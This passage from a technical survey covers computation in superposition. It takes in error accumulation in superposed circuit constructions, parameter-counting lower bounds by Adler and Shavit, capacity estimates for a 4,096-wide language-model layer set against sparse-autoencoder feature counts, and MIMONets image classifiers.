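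This estimate holds for one layer, but the 2024 calculation for several layers was wrong. An inactive network's weights still process the noise it has picked up and write the result back, where the active networks read it. If nothing stops this, each layer multiplies the error by about √(Tw/d). Tw is larger than d whenever the small networks are in superposition, so this factor is above 1 in every case where the construction would save neurons.

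### The corrected construction

A corrected construction from June 2025 keeps most of this noise out of the next layer. It copies each small neuron onto S large neurons, chosen so that neurons from two different small networks never share more than one large neuron. It also reshuffles the assignments at every layer so the same networks do not keep interfering with each other.

Each small network must also output exactly zero when it is inactive and receives only weak input. A neuron in the large network that serves only inactive small networks then stays off, because the noise is too weak to activate it. Noise can pass only through the neurons that active small networks are using.

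The largest errors now arise in two steps. First, the active networks leak into the inactive ones, giving each inactive network an error of about √(kw/d). In the next layer, these errors leak back into the active networks and add up to about w√(kT)/d. Errors in the active networks grow only as the square root of the number of layers, and those in the inactive networks do not accumulate from layer to layer.

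The returning noise first appears in the second layer, so experiments on single-layer networks cannot show whether a network has learned to suppress it.

To keep the typical error small, T must be well below d²/(kw²). Keeping it small for every small network on every input costs another factor of k, so the limit becomes

T ≈ d² / (k²w²)

up to logarithmic factors. This is an estimate that treats the errors as normally distributed, not a proof. Since d/w networks fit side by side without any superposition, the construction saves neurons in the worst case only if k² is smaller than d/w.

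### A test with rotations

In December 2025, the designers tested the construction on a network whose weights they set by hand. Each small network, or circuit, had to rotate a two-dimensional vector at each step by a fixed angle specific to that circuit, but only if an on/off signal was on. A plain rotation would not work because it turns a small noisy vector into another small noisy vector rather than zero.

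Each circuit used four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the on/off signal. The two signal neurons formed a step function that turned values below ¼ into 0 and values above ¾ into 1, much like one step of the staircase in the error-correction layer. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 circuits if they shared no neurons, but it held 557. Each circuit neuron had six copies in the large network.

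The vectors had length 1, so an error of 1 was no better than always guessing the mean. With one active circuit, the average circuit beat this baseline for the first four of five rotations, and all 557 circuits beat it for the first two. With two active circuits, all 557 beat it only for the first rotation. With three, at least one circuit failed to beat it on some input at the first rotation.

The theory predicted the errors well while they were small, but deeper in the network they grew much faster than predicted. The calculation assumes that inactive circuits never switch on, but if the error in an inactive circuit's on/off signal exceeds ¼, it gets through the step function. The circuit then begins to switch on and creates noise for the others, which can switch on more circuits.

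One of the designers later estimated that the construction works when T(w/d)² is below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, w is their width and d is the number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that fits side by side. The test used 557 circuits, which gives a value of 0.009. The limit on T grows with d², so the construction should do better in wider networks. If the same threshold holds at 4,000 neurons, they could hold 4,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 side by side.

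Extra error-correction layers could restore the on/off signals, but they could restore the rotating vectors only if these had a limited set of permitted angles. The test also kept the same circuits active throughout, so the network could have prevented the runaway errors by storing the signals at the start and copying them forward. This shortcut would not always be available in a trained network, where the results of earlier layers would probably determine which circuits the later layers use.

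### An exact construction for one active circuit

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) avoids interference altogether when k = 1. The construction divides d neurons into d/w blocks and assigns each circuit its own ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The input specifies the pair and places the circuit's data in block i. A large negative bias turns off every block in the next layer except j, so only the weights from i to j, which hold the circuit's first layer, have any effect. The second layer's weights then carry the data back from j to i, and later layers continue to alternate between the two blocks.

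There are (d/w)² ordered pairs, so the network holds (d/w)² circuits without error. It needs two more layers than the circuits have, to load the input and unload the output. It also needs d/w + log₂(d/w) extra neurons, rounded up, to keep track of the pair.

Gibson tested a slightly less compact version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a network of 1,280 neurons. The circuits would have needed 131,072 neurons if placed side by side. The test covered only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so the step can be repeated.

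The method does not directly extend to larger k. Suppose one active circuit uses blocks 1 and 2 and another uses blocks 3 and 4. Blocks 2 and 4 must both be open, so block 2 receives its signal from block 1 but also equally strong interference from block 3, through weights that belong to a third circuit.

A commenter on *Ping pong computation in superposition* raised a more basic objection. The set-up allows the input to carry an arbitrary code for the active circuit, and this code could contain the circuit's weights. The network could then run a general-purpose emulator instead of storing the circuits, whereas a real network would have to store that information somewhere. Gibson agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up and suggested considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width.

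Gibson prefers exact constructions because networks can amplify small errors so strongly that the constants in asymptotic results become hard to estimate. The rotation test supports this concern, since the circuits failed at sizes that seemed well within the limit given by the leading-order formula.

### Signs of error correction in trained models

If a trained network corrects errors, slightly perturbing its activations should barely affect its output until the perturbation is large enough, when the output should change suddenly. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel reported plateaus of this kind around the activations of GPT-2 small. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence of error correction.

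*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar pattern when activations move gradually from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changes within a region and then changes sharply at its boundary. Networks with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and with model size. The path between two prompts typically crosses only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switch on or off along the way.

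Error correction for superposition has to suppress interference between features while preserving the features, so a network that does this should respond more strongly to changes along feature directions than to changes along other directions. Plateaus alone do not show that a network is correcting interference, because a network could be equally insensitive to small changes in every direction.

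Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models. They turned the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far they could go before the activations near the end of the model changed substantially. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the sizes of the change along the two directions, each scaled by the model's sensitivity to it. They modelled the response as depending on

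|x|^p + |y|^p

If p is 2, the model's response depends only on the overall size of the scaled change, so it can single out at most d directions, fewer than superposition requires. If p is above 2, the model responds less to a mixture of two directions than to a change of the same size along either one alone.

The measured p was about 2.3 for directions that represent a known contrast, such as male and female. These directions come from subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a matched set. Two other kinds of candidate feature direction, including those from a sparse autoencoder, gave smaller values that were still above 2. Random directions and the main axes of variation in the activations gave about 2. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions moved away from them.

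The effect is small. For two directions with equal sensitivity, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture must be only about 5% larger than either direction alone to have the same impact. The result supports feature-specific error correction, but it does not show that the models have more such directions than dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that this question cannot be settled without knowing the true features.

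*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared natural activations, taken from real text, with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. The natural activation vectors generally grew moderately in length as they passed through a model's layers, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer, ranking activations by this change in length alone placed a natural one above a synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. The layers also pushed pairs of natural activations apart, while pairs of synthetic ones usually stayed in a shared region.

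After more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers, whereas the theoretical design uses separate correction layers. But the growth rate is only an indirect sign that an activation has returned to a natural region, and a network could have such regions without storing any features in superposition. Li and colleagues also caution that trained networks do not necessarily use the mechanisms in the theoretical constructions.

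## Why parameters limit how much can be computed

Even a layer that removed all interference could compute only a limited number of features, because its weights have to specify which features to compute and a d × d weight matrix can hold only so much information. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) used this observation to derive the first lower bounds on the neurons and parameters needed for computation in superposition.

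### Counting functions

Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any function in a family, and only its parameters determine which one it computes. B bits of parameters have 2^B possible settings, and each setting gives one function, so covering N functions requires at least log₂ N bits. Only a few of the functions can have shorter descriptions.

Adler and Shavit apply this to lists of pairwise ANDs. Let M be the number of ANDs on the list. The network must output the first AND in position 1, the second in position 2 and so on. Four inputs form six pairs, which gives these counts:

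| ANDs on the list | Ordered lists | Bits needed | Unordered sets | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 120 | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The order matters because, in a network, an output's position is the direction along which later layers read it.

M ANDs can be ordered in M! ways, even if we fix which pairs are on the list. Since log₂ M! is roughly M log₂(M/e), the parameters must store on the order of M log M bits. For a million ANDs, that is 18.5 million bits.

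This count makes no assumptions about the activation function, the wiring or the way the network stores its inputs. Converting bits into neurons does require assumptions. Adler and Shavit take a fixed number of layers, each with a d × d weight matrix, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The network then holds order d² bits, so

d must be at least of order √(M log M),

and a network of width d can compute at most order d²/log d features. With two layers and 8 bits per weight, a million ANDs need a width of at least 1,075. Doubling the layers or the bits per weight would lower this by a factor of √2.

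The parameters are needed mostly to specify arbitrary connections between inputs and outputs, and computing the AND itself requires few. Adler and Shavit prove the same bound for networks that only copy each of M inputs to a new position, using the fact that there are M! ways to rearrange them.

### Allowing for errors

A network that is allowed to make mistakes might need fewer bits, depending on which inputs we use to test it. If M is much smaller than the number of possible pairs, two randomly chosen inputs are almost never a pair on the list, so a network that always outputs 0 would be right nearly every time with no parameters.

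Adler and Shavit therefore fix the M pairs, vary only their order, and test the network on M inputs, each of which activates exactly one listed pair. The correct output always contains a single 1, and the order of the pairs determines its position.

Suppose the network may be wrong on a share ε of these inputs, where ε is below ½. Two orders that disagree on more than 2ε of the inputs still need different parameters, because no network can be within ε of both. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. We therefore only need to count a set of orders in which every two disagree this much. Repeatedly picking an order and discarding all those too similar to it yields at least ((1 − 2ε)M)! orders, so the number of bits the parameters need still grows as M log M. With a million ANDs and an error rate of 10%, the requirement falls only from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

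If the order of the outputs does not matter, the bound is weaker. An error-free network needs about M log₂(N/M) bits, where N is the number of possible pairs. If the network may be wrong on fewer than an eighth of the test inputs, and M is at most N/2, Adler and Shavit prove only that it needs on the order of M bits.

### The gap between storing and computing

For a fixed number of active features, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Before this bound, nothing ruled out computing that many as well. The bound implies an exponential gap, because storing M features takes a width of order log M, whereas computing M arbitrary features takes at least order √(M log M). Doubling the width roughly squares the number of features a layer can store, but only about quadruples the number it can compute.

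Part of the gap arises because storage capacity counts only the activations, while the computing bound counts the weights. Storage capacity leaves out the m × d numbers that specify the feature directions, just as capacity figures for vector symbolic architectures leave out the codebook. Those directions can be random, so they need not encode any choice, whereas the weights must encode a choice among at least M! functions.

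### A construction that nearly meets the bound

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes any list of M pairwise ANDs using on the order of √M log M neurons, which is within a factor of √(log M) of the lower bound. Both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. The network represents each feature by a random set of about log M neurons and reads the feature by averaging those neurons.

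The simplest part of the design gives each output a channel, a random set of about log M neurons that overlaps with other channels.

1. Send both inputs of an AND to every neuron in its channel.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on.
3. Average the neurons in each channel. The average is 1 if the AND is true and small if it is false.
4. Write each average onto a new random set of neurons, and round every neuron to exactly 0 or 1.

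As in the universal-AND layer, consecutive linear steps combine into one matrix, so the finished network never needs a separate neuron for each output.

Nine neurons can serve twelve channels this way. If neurons 1 to 9 fill a 3 × 3 grid row by row, the three rows, three columns and six diagonals (wrapping around the edges) form twelve groups of three neurons, and no two groups share more than one neuron. Each group computes one AND of two inputs, for 24 inputs in all. Inputs A and B use the top row, neurons 1, 2 and 3. Inputs C and D use the left column, neurons 1, 4 and 7.

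| Active inputs | Neurons that fire | Reading of A AND B | Reading of C AND D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | ⅓ |
| A, C | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| A, C and one input from each of the other two columns | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | ⅓ |

A threshold of ½ gives the right answer for all twelve ANDs when at most two inputs are active. In the last row, four inputs are active and the reading of A AND B is 1 even though B is off.

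Channels become crowded when one input feeds many outputs. Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that an input can affect its feature influence. An input with influence t must connect to t channels, or about t log M neurons. In a network of width d, two such inputs share about (t log M)²/d neurons by chance. At a width of √M log M, this overlap exceeds the log M neurons in a channel once t exceeds M^(1/4). Adler and Shavit therefore sort the ANDs into three groups and give each group its own neurons.

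- If both inputs have an influence of at most M^(1/4), the network uses output channels.
- If both have more, it gives each input one random set of neurons to use in all its ANDs, and reads an AND from the neurons that two sets share, as in the universal-AND layer. There is room for this because at most 2M^(3/4) inputs can have so much influence.
- If one input has more and the other does not, the network combines the two methods. Inputs that affect more than √M outputs need extra care, because two of them together would set off a large share of the neurons. One neuron detects this case and switches off the whole group, while the second group computes the AND of the two inputs.

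For a million outputs, the cases divide at influences of about 32 and 1,000. Adler and Shavit say that the low-influence case covers most real situations, but they give no measurements. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found output channels in small trained networks (*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, 2025).

The design uses a fixed number of layers and order M log² M parameters, which average a constant number of bits each. For every input with at most two active features, each neuron that stores the results ends at exactly the correct value. The weights are random, but the designer can test all pairs of inputs and draw new weights if any test fails. Because the networks leave no error, any number of them can run in sequence. By contrast, the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues need a width of order M^(2/3) for M gates per level and leave a small error at each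 stage.

The main weakness is that only two inputs can be active at once. To allow k active inputs, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and assign the inputs to copies at random, so that every pair of active inputs shares at least one copy with no other active input. This multiplies the width by order k2^k log m. For k = 10, the factor is above 10,000 before including the logarithm, and an increase that large would cancel any saving at realistic sizes. The lower bound uses only cases with two active inputs, so it doesn't grow with k. These results therefore leave a wide range of possible widths when more inputs are active.

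### One fixed function or any of many

The universal-AND layer seems to break the bound. For all pairs of a million features, √(M log₂ M) is about 4.4 million neurons. But the earlier example of such a layer needed only a million neurons to work on almost all inputs, and the width proven to be sufficient grows only as a power of log m.

Accuracy does not explain the difference. Hänni and colleagues allow an error of ε in each reading, but Shi and colleagues point out that a threshold at ½ turns any reading with an error below ½ into an exact answer. The lower bound also permits errors.

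The difference is that universal AND is a single function. It corresponds to the last row of the first table, where there is only one set containing all six pairs, so specifying it takes zero bits. The designer can build the layer, or even use random weights, without knowing which ANDs will be needed.

If the ANDs must be in a particular order, the readout has to encode that order. Each of the M outputs has its own d readout weights, and together these M × d weights can hold order M log M bits even when d is small. Adler and Shavit's bound on neurons does not apply to this readout because the bound is derived for square matrices. A following layer of width d has only d² weights, so it can select only a limited number of arbitrary ANDs from those the universal-AND layer computes.

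A fixed function still has to keep its possible inputs apart, which sets a much lower limit. Li and colleagues consider T threshold units reading a vector of width d. The units can divide the vectors into at most (eT)^d groups. There are at least (m/k)^k sets of k active features, and every set makes a different collection of pairwise ANDs true. It follows that

d ≥ k ln(m/k) / (1 + ln T)

if the units get every input right. For ten active features out of a million, with one unit for each pair, this requires only 5 dimensions. The polynomial code described earlier uses 20.

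### Pruning, distillation and parameter counts

Adler and Shavit describe their bound as an explicit limit on model compression. Developers compress models by deleting weights (pruning), storing them with fewer bits (quantisation) or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one (distillation).

All of these methods start from one trained model, and the bound does not apply to any single function. For example, a list that pairs every feature with the next one can be described in one line, however long the list is. The bound applies to a compression method that must work for every possible list, because most lists need order M log M bits whatever the method. A trained model's features presumably follow some pattern, but we cannot use the bound to determine how much of one. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that anyone who applies the bound to pruning or distillation must first show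 that the model's task satisfies the bound's assumptions.

The limit is also weaker in practice because it bounds only the total number of bits, so a network could have fewer weights if the remaining ones had more digits. The bound also assumes that the network gives the right output on most of the inputs that activate a listed pair. A compressed model that dropped the rarest features could therefore need fewer bits and still score well on a test of average performance.

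Adler and Shavit also conclude that a network's parameter count gives a good estimate of how many features it computes. Their lower bound supports only the weaker claim that P parameters of fixed precision can specify at most order P/log P arbitrary features. The construction comes close to this limit, but only with designed weights and at most two active inputs. A trained network can compute far fewer features. The small universal-AND model in *Compressed Computation* (2025) does not approach the theoretical limits, because its designer restricted only the number of neurons and allowed plenty of parameters.

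A network can also exceed the ceiling if we count every readable feature. A random layer makes all pairwise ANDs readable, even though nobody chose them. The parameter count is therefore a good estimate only of the number of features that the network had to learn one by one, and only if training uses most of the available capacity. For such features, it is still a better guide than width. It also fits the result that packing T small networks of n parameters each into a large one took about kTn parameters.

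Whether the bound applies to language models is an open question. Adler and Shavit suggest considering all shuffles of a training text of r words. If training on any two sufficiently different shuffles produced functions that disagree on enough inputs, the architecture would need order r log r bits of parameters. They do not attempt a proof. The condition seems doubtful, because two random shuffles have the same word frequencies and almost no other structure to learn, so training on them might produce nearly the same function.

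### Inputs that are not sparse

Adler and Shavit's construction needs sparse inputs, and a conjecture from complexity theory suggests that this is unavoidable for a single layer. The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide whether any two of N vectors of zeros and ones are orthogonal, meaning they never have a 1 in the same place. Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons, and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is that no algorithm is substantially faster. As *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states it, for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in time N^(2−ε) for vectors of length c log N.

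Two vectors x and y are orthogonal exactly when x₁ AND y₁, x₂ AND y₂ and all the other ANDs are 0, so an efficient way to compute many ANDs at once could speed up the search. Adler and Shavit credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with the precise statement that the conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute M pairwise ANDs on arbitrary inputs with a width that grows more slowly than M/log M.

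This is evidence that dense inputs rule out even a small amount of superposition in one layer, but it is only as strong as the conjecture. Williams suggests in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* that the links between the problem and small circuits might also offer a way to refute the conjecture.

If the neurons have limited precision, counting states gives a similar limit without relying on a conjecture. If M pairs have no inputs in common and any combination of inputs can be on, the M outputs can take 2^M combinations of values. A layer of d neurons with b bits each has at most 2^(bd) states, so d must be at least M/b. Sparsity removes this obstacle, because 2 log₂ m bits are enough to identify any input with at most two active features.

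## An estimate for a layer of realistic width

This estimate uses a layer with d = 4,096 dimensions, the width of the open language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and m = 1,000,000 features. A million features is plausible for this width. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that a dictionary of that size has been published for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, which is only 2,304 dimensions wide. The figures below were calculated for this estimate from the formulas in the earlier sections and are not results from the papers. They assume random feature directions and random sets of active features with equal strengths.

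### Retrieving bundled items

How many items can the layer hold if clean-up must retrieve each one with 99% accuracy? With k items the signal-to-noise ratio is s = √(4,096/k). Frady and colleagues show that the right item then beats any single wrong one with probability Φ(s/√2). A union bound adds up the chances of losing to each of the 999,999 wrong items:

999,999 × (1 − Φ(s/√2)) ≤ 0.01

Each chance can be at most one in 100 million, so s/√2 must be 5.61. This gives s² = 63 and k = 4,096/63 = 65.

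The union bound is too pessimistic because all the wrong items are compared with the same correct reading. When that reading happens to be low, many wrong readings exceed it at once, and the bound counts each of them separately. The retrieval integral avoids this double counting and requires an s² of only about 53, which allows 77 items.

At 77 items, the chance of getting every one right is 46% if errors are independent. For a 99% chance that the whole set is right, the limit falls to about 52 items.

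### Reading every pairwise AND

The next question is how many features can be active if one layer of threshold units reads the AND of every pair. We take the four width formulas of Li and colleagues, set the width to 4,096 and solve for k. For a million features, λ₀ = √(2 ln m) is 5.26. For error-free output with the optimised threshold, trying k = 24 gives λ₁ = √(2 ln 24) = 2.52 and a width of

24 × (3 × 2.52 + 5.26)² ≈ 3,940

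which fits. With k = 25 the width is about 4,140, which does not. The table gives the solutions for all four formulas, next to those for their limiting forms.

| Criterion | Threshold | k from the full formula | Limiting form | k from the limiting form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors go to zero | Midpoint | 15.5 | 16 k ln m | 18.5 |
| No errors, with high probability | Midpoint | 17.5 | 8 k ln m | 37 |
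| Expected errors go to zero | Optimised | 23.3 | 4 k ln m | 74 |
| No errors, with high probability | Optimised | 24.8 | 2 k ln m | 148 |

The limiting forms are much further apart than the full formulas because they leave out λ₁, treating ln k as negligible compared with ln m. At k = 24, ln k is 3.2 and ln m is 13.8, so neglecting ln k is already a poor approximation, and taking square roots makes it worse. In the last formula λ₁ also has a coefficient of 3, so the omitted term, 3λ₁ = 7.6, is larger than the remaining term, λ₀ = 5.3. For the omitted term to be a tenth of the other, m would have to be k⁹⁰⁰, which is 10⁹⁰⁰ with ten active features.

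A layer designed using the last limiting form would fail badly. With 148 active features, the units would produce about 700,000 false ANDs on a typical input, compared with 10,878 true ones.

The full formulas are not exact at this size either, but we can estimate how often errors occur from the distribution of the extreme readings. With 24 active features and the optimised threshold, about 90% of inputs produce no errors. For 99% of inputs to produce no errors, k can be at most about 19.

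Reading single features is easier than reading ANDs, and the corresponding formula, k(λ₁ + λ₀)², allows 61 active features. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of the whole vector can handle more. Li and colleagues cite a result that it needs a width of about 2k ln(m/k) for typical noiseless inputs with nonnegative strengths, which would allow about 246 active features. A guarantee for every possible input requires much more width. At this width, the random construction that Garg and colleagues analysed guarantees linear readings correct to within ½ for only three active features.

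These limits apply only to reading the inputs. With 24 active features, 276 ANDs are true, and a later layer could use them only if they were represented in its own activation vector. If that vector also has 4,096 dimensions and gives each of the 500 billion possible ANDs its own random direction, the single-feature formula allows 40 true ANDs. Nine active features produce 36 and ten produce 45, so k could be at most nine.

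### The parameter ceiling

Adler and Shavit put the maximum number of arbitrary features that a layer of width d can compute at order d²/log d, with an unknown constant factor. If that constant is one, the maximum at d = 4,096 is 1.4 million features with base-2 logarithms, or 2.0 million with natural logarithms.

Counting bits removes the unknown constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 8 bits per weight holds 134 million bits. Picking one of the 500 billion possible ANDs takes about 39 bits, so the matrix can specify an arbitrary list of at most about 3.5 million ANDs. A language model layer has several matrices, however. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights in 32 layers, so each layer has at most 250 million, or 15 times d². At 8 bits per weight, that raises the ceiling to about 50 million ANDs. A million computed features per layer is therefore a cautious estimate of the ceiling.

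Interference is the binding limit when many features are active, because the parameter ceiling does not depend on k. Parameters are the binding limit when the number of functions is large, because interference depends on that number only through a logarithm. For example, if the layer read only 1.4 million randomly chosen ANDs instead of all 500 billion, it could have about 36 active features with the midpoint threshold and 99% of inputs free of errors. That is only about double the 19 that the full set allows. The retrieval limit does not bind in either case. It is the loosest of the three for k, because it tolerates some wrong items and clean-up only has to find the highest reading.

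The next table varies the width and the number of features. The AND columns use the full formulas, rounded down.

| d | m | Items retrieved with 99% accuracy each | k for all ANDs, expected errors, midpoint | k for all ANDs, no errors, optimised | d²/log₂ d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 million | 19 | 4 | 7 | 0.1 million |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 90 | 18 | 26 | 1.4 million |
| 4,096 | 1 million | 77 | 15 | 24 | 1.4 million |
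| 4,096 | 1 billion | 57 | 11 | 21 | 1.4 million |
| 12,288 | 1 million | 230 | 43 | 63 | 11 million |

Increasing the number of features a thousandfold lowers the number that can be active at once from 24 to 21. The estimate therefore depends little on the guess of a million features and mainly on how many are actually active at once.

### How many features are active in real models

The best available evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Their published counts of active features per token (a word or word fragment) vary widely.

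*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses dictionaries for three Gemma 3 models with 10 to 20 active features, among the sparsest available. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Delisle and Tan measured 29 to 35 active features in six published dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. Other developers fix the number in advance. The Qwen team chose 50 or 100 for the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses 128 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

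Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that most of these numbers are too low. They trained dictionaries with different numbers of active features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested how well a few dictionary features could identify labelled concepts. In both models, performance peaked at around 200 active features. They caution that their measure for choosing the number is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one.

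The last column of the table gives the width needed to read every AND without error, assuming the optimised threshold and a million features.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Source | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 12B and 27B) | 16,384 | 10–20 | *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | 1,400–3,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 or 131,072 | 29–35 | Delisle and Tan | 4,900–6,200 |
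| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* | 9,300 or 20,600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32,768 | 128 | *ScopeSAE* | 27,300 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | about 200 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 45,100 |

All the counts for models of width 4,096 are above the limit of 24. If they are even roughly right, a single layer of threshold units cannot compute the ANDs of all the features in these layers without error. The layers could still be useful with some errors. With 100 active features and a well-chosen threshold, a linear readout of all the single features would typically miss about two of the 100 and report about eight that are absent.

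The dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained. Delisle and Tan found that the Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries left out 32% to 42% of the variance. After excluding the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, they found that the Qwen3-8B dictionaries left out 24% to 33% with 50 active features and 21% to 28% with 100. The unexplained part interferes with readings as other activity does, whatever it contains. If it is random and makes up 37% of the variance, the AND units can handle 16 active features instead of 24.

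### Unequal strengths and correlations

Unequal strengths lower the estimate. The interference on a reading depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so one feature of strength 10 interferes as much as a hundred features of strength 1. If strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average square is 2, and the interference equals that of twice as many features of strength 1. A fixed threshold also becomes unreliable. Even without interference, the AND unit would miss the 44% of active pairs whose strengths add up to less than 3/2.

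The most extreme case is massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Excluding the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. At that level, a randomly oriented readout would have about 300 times as much interference as it would without that direction. But a readout can avoid one known direction by giving up one dimension out of 4,096, so massive activations need not reduce capacity much if the network has learned to do this.

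Correlations between features can raise or lower the estimate. Shi and colleagues point out that rarely co-occurring features can point in opposite directions with little interference, which allows more features than the random model does. Features that often occur together may need more separation, though in some toy models their overlaps help with reconstruction.

Correlations between features also distort the counts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained a dictionary that could use only five at a time. It mixed correlated features together and reached a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with the true directions, also restricted to five, had an error of 4.88, so training favoured the wrong features. A dictionary with 30 active features may reconstruct a layer fairly well because each of its features stands for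 several real ones. In that case, the true k is higher and the layer is further over the limit.

### Precision and token positions

Numerical precision hardly affects the interference limits. It takes about 400 bits to specify which 24 of a million features are active, and about 1,470 bits for 100 features, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 8 bits each holds 32,768 bits. Rounding also adds little noise. With 24 active features, each entry of the vector has a typical size of 0.077. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover four times that size in each direction, rounding adds an error of about 0.0007 to a reading, compared with 0.077 from interference. Massive activations can change this, because if the same 256 levels had to cover a range a hundred times wider, rounding would add about as much noise as interference does. Precision does affect the parameter ceiling, which falls almost in proportion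 to the number of bits per weight.

A language model has a separate activation vector at every token position, and later layers can combine information from different positions. The model can therefore store more about a text than a single vector could hold. This does not raise the parameter ceiling, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

Errors also become more likely as a text gets longer. With 19 active features, 99% of tokens produce no false or missing ANDs, but a text of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one such error. If tokens fail independently, a 99% chance of no errors anywhere in the text would require limiting each token to about 12 active features.

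## Systems built to compute on superposed data

The previous estimate depended on a guess about how many features are active in a trained model. In some systems, engineers add several inputs into one vector themselves and run the network once, usually to save computation. They know exactly how many items share the vector, so the accuracy of these systems tests the capacity theory.

### One pass for several images

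Menet, Hersche and colleagues used binding and unbinding to send several inputs through one network together in *MIMONets* (2023). Their image classifier, MIMOConv, processes k images this way.

1. Pass each image separately through the first layer, which describes every pixel by 64 numbers.
2. Bind each image to its own random key, by circular convolution of the key with the 64 numbers at each pixel.
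3. Add the k bound images.
4. Run the remaining layers once, on the sum.
5. Multiply the final vector of 640 numbers by a separate matrix for each key to extract that image's result, then classify it.

Training fits the matrices in step 5. The original keys would not unbind the result, because the layers have transformed the vectors.

To keep the images from mixing, the network f must make f(u + v) close to f(u) + f(v) for any two bound images u and v. A linear layer satisfies this exactly, but a ReLU does not. If a neuron receives 3 from one image and −2 from the other, applying a ReLU to each input separately and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3, whereas applying it to their sum gives 1.

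Menet and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope. With a slope of ½, the separate outputs in the example are 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so the gap halves. They also penalised weights that changed the inner products between vectors, so that nearly perpendicular inputs would stay nearly perpendicular. However, they prove that any map that preserves all inner products is linear, so a stack of such layers could compute no more than a single linear layer.

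The table compares MIMOConv with WideResNet, a standard 28-layer image classifier. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Network | Images per pass | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 1 | 96.8% | 81.6% | 5.3 billion |
| WideResNet with the penalty | 1 | 97.3% | 82.4% | 5.3 billion |
| MIMOConv | 1 | 97.5% | 83.2% | 5.3 billion |
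| MIMOConv | 2 | 96.9% | 82.3% | 2.7 billion |
| MIMOConv | 4 | 95.6% | 78.4% | 1.3 billion |

With two images, MIMOConv slightly outperforms the ordinary WideResNet. Single-image MIMOConv is a fairer baseline, though, because it has the same keys and penalty. Compared with that baseline, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100 with two images, and by 1.9 and 4.8 points with four.

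### What limits the number of images

If we treat each class as a random code in the final vector, the retrieval formula of Frady and colleagues roughly predicts a signal-to-noise ratio of √(640/4), or 12.6, for four images in 640 dimensions. At that ratio, random codes would almost never confuse one of 100 classes with another, so interference in the final vector does not explain the loss of 4.8 points.

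The prediction is very different for a smaller version that Menet and colleagues tested on handwritten digits. It had a tenth of the width, which left 64 dimensions at the end, and processed 16 images at once. The signal-to-noise ratio is then only 2, and the retrieval integral gives 67% accuracy for ten classes. The network did better, reaching 80.4%, probably because the codes and unbinding matrices were trained, but interference in the vector is a plausible limit here.

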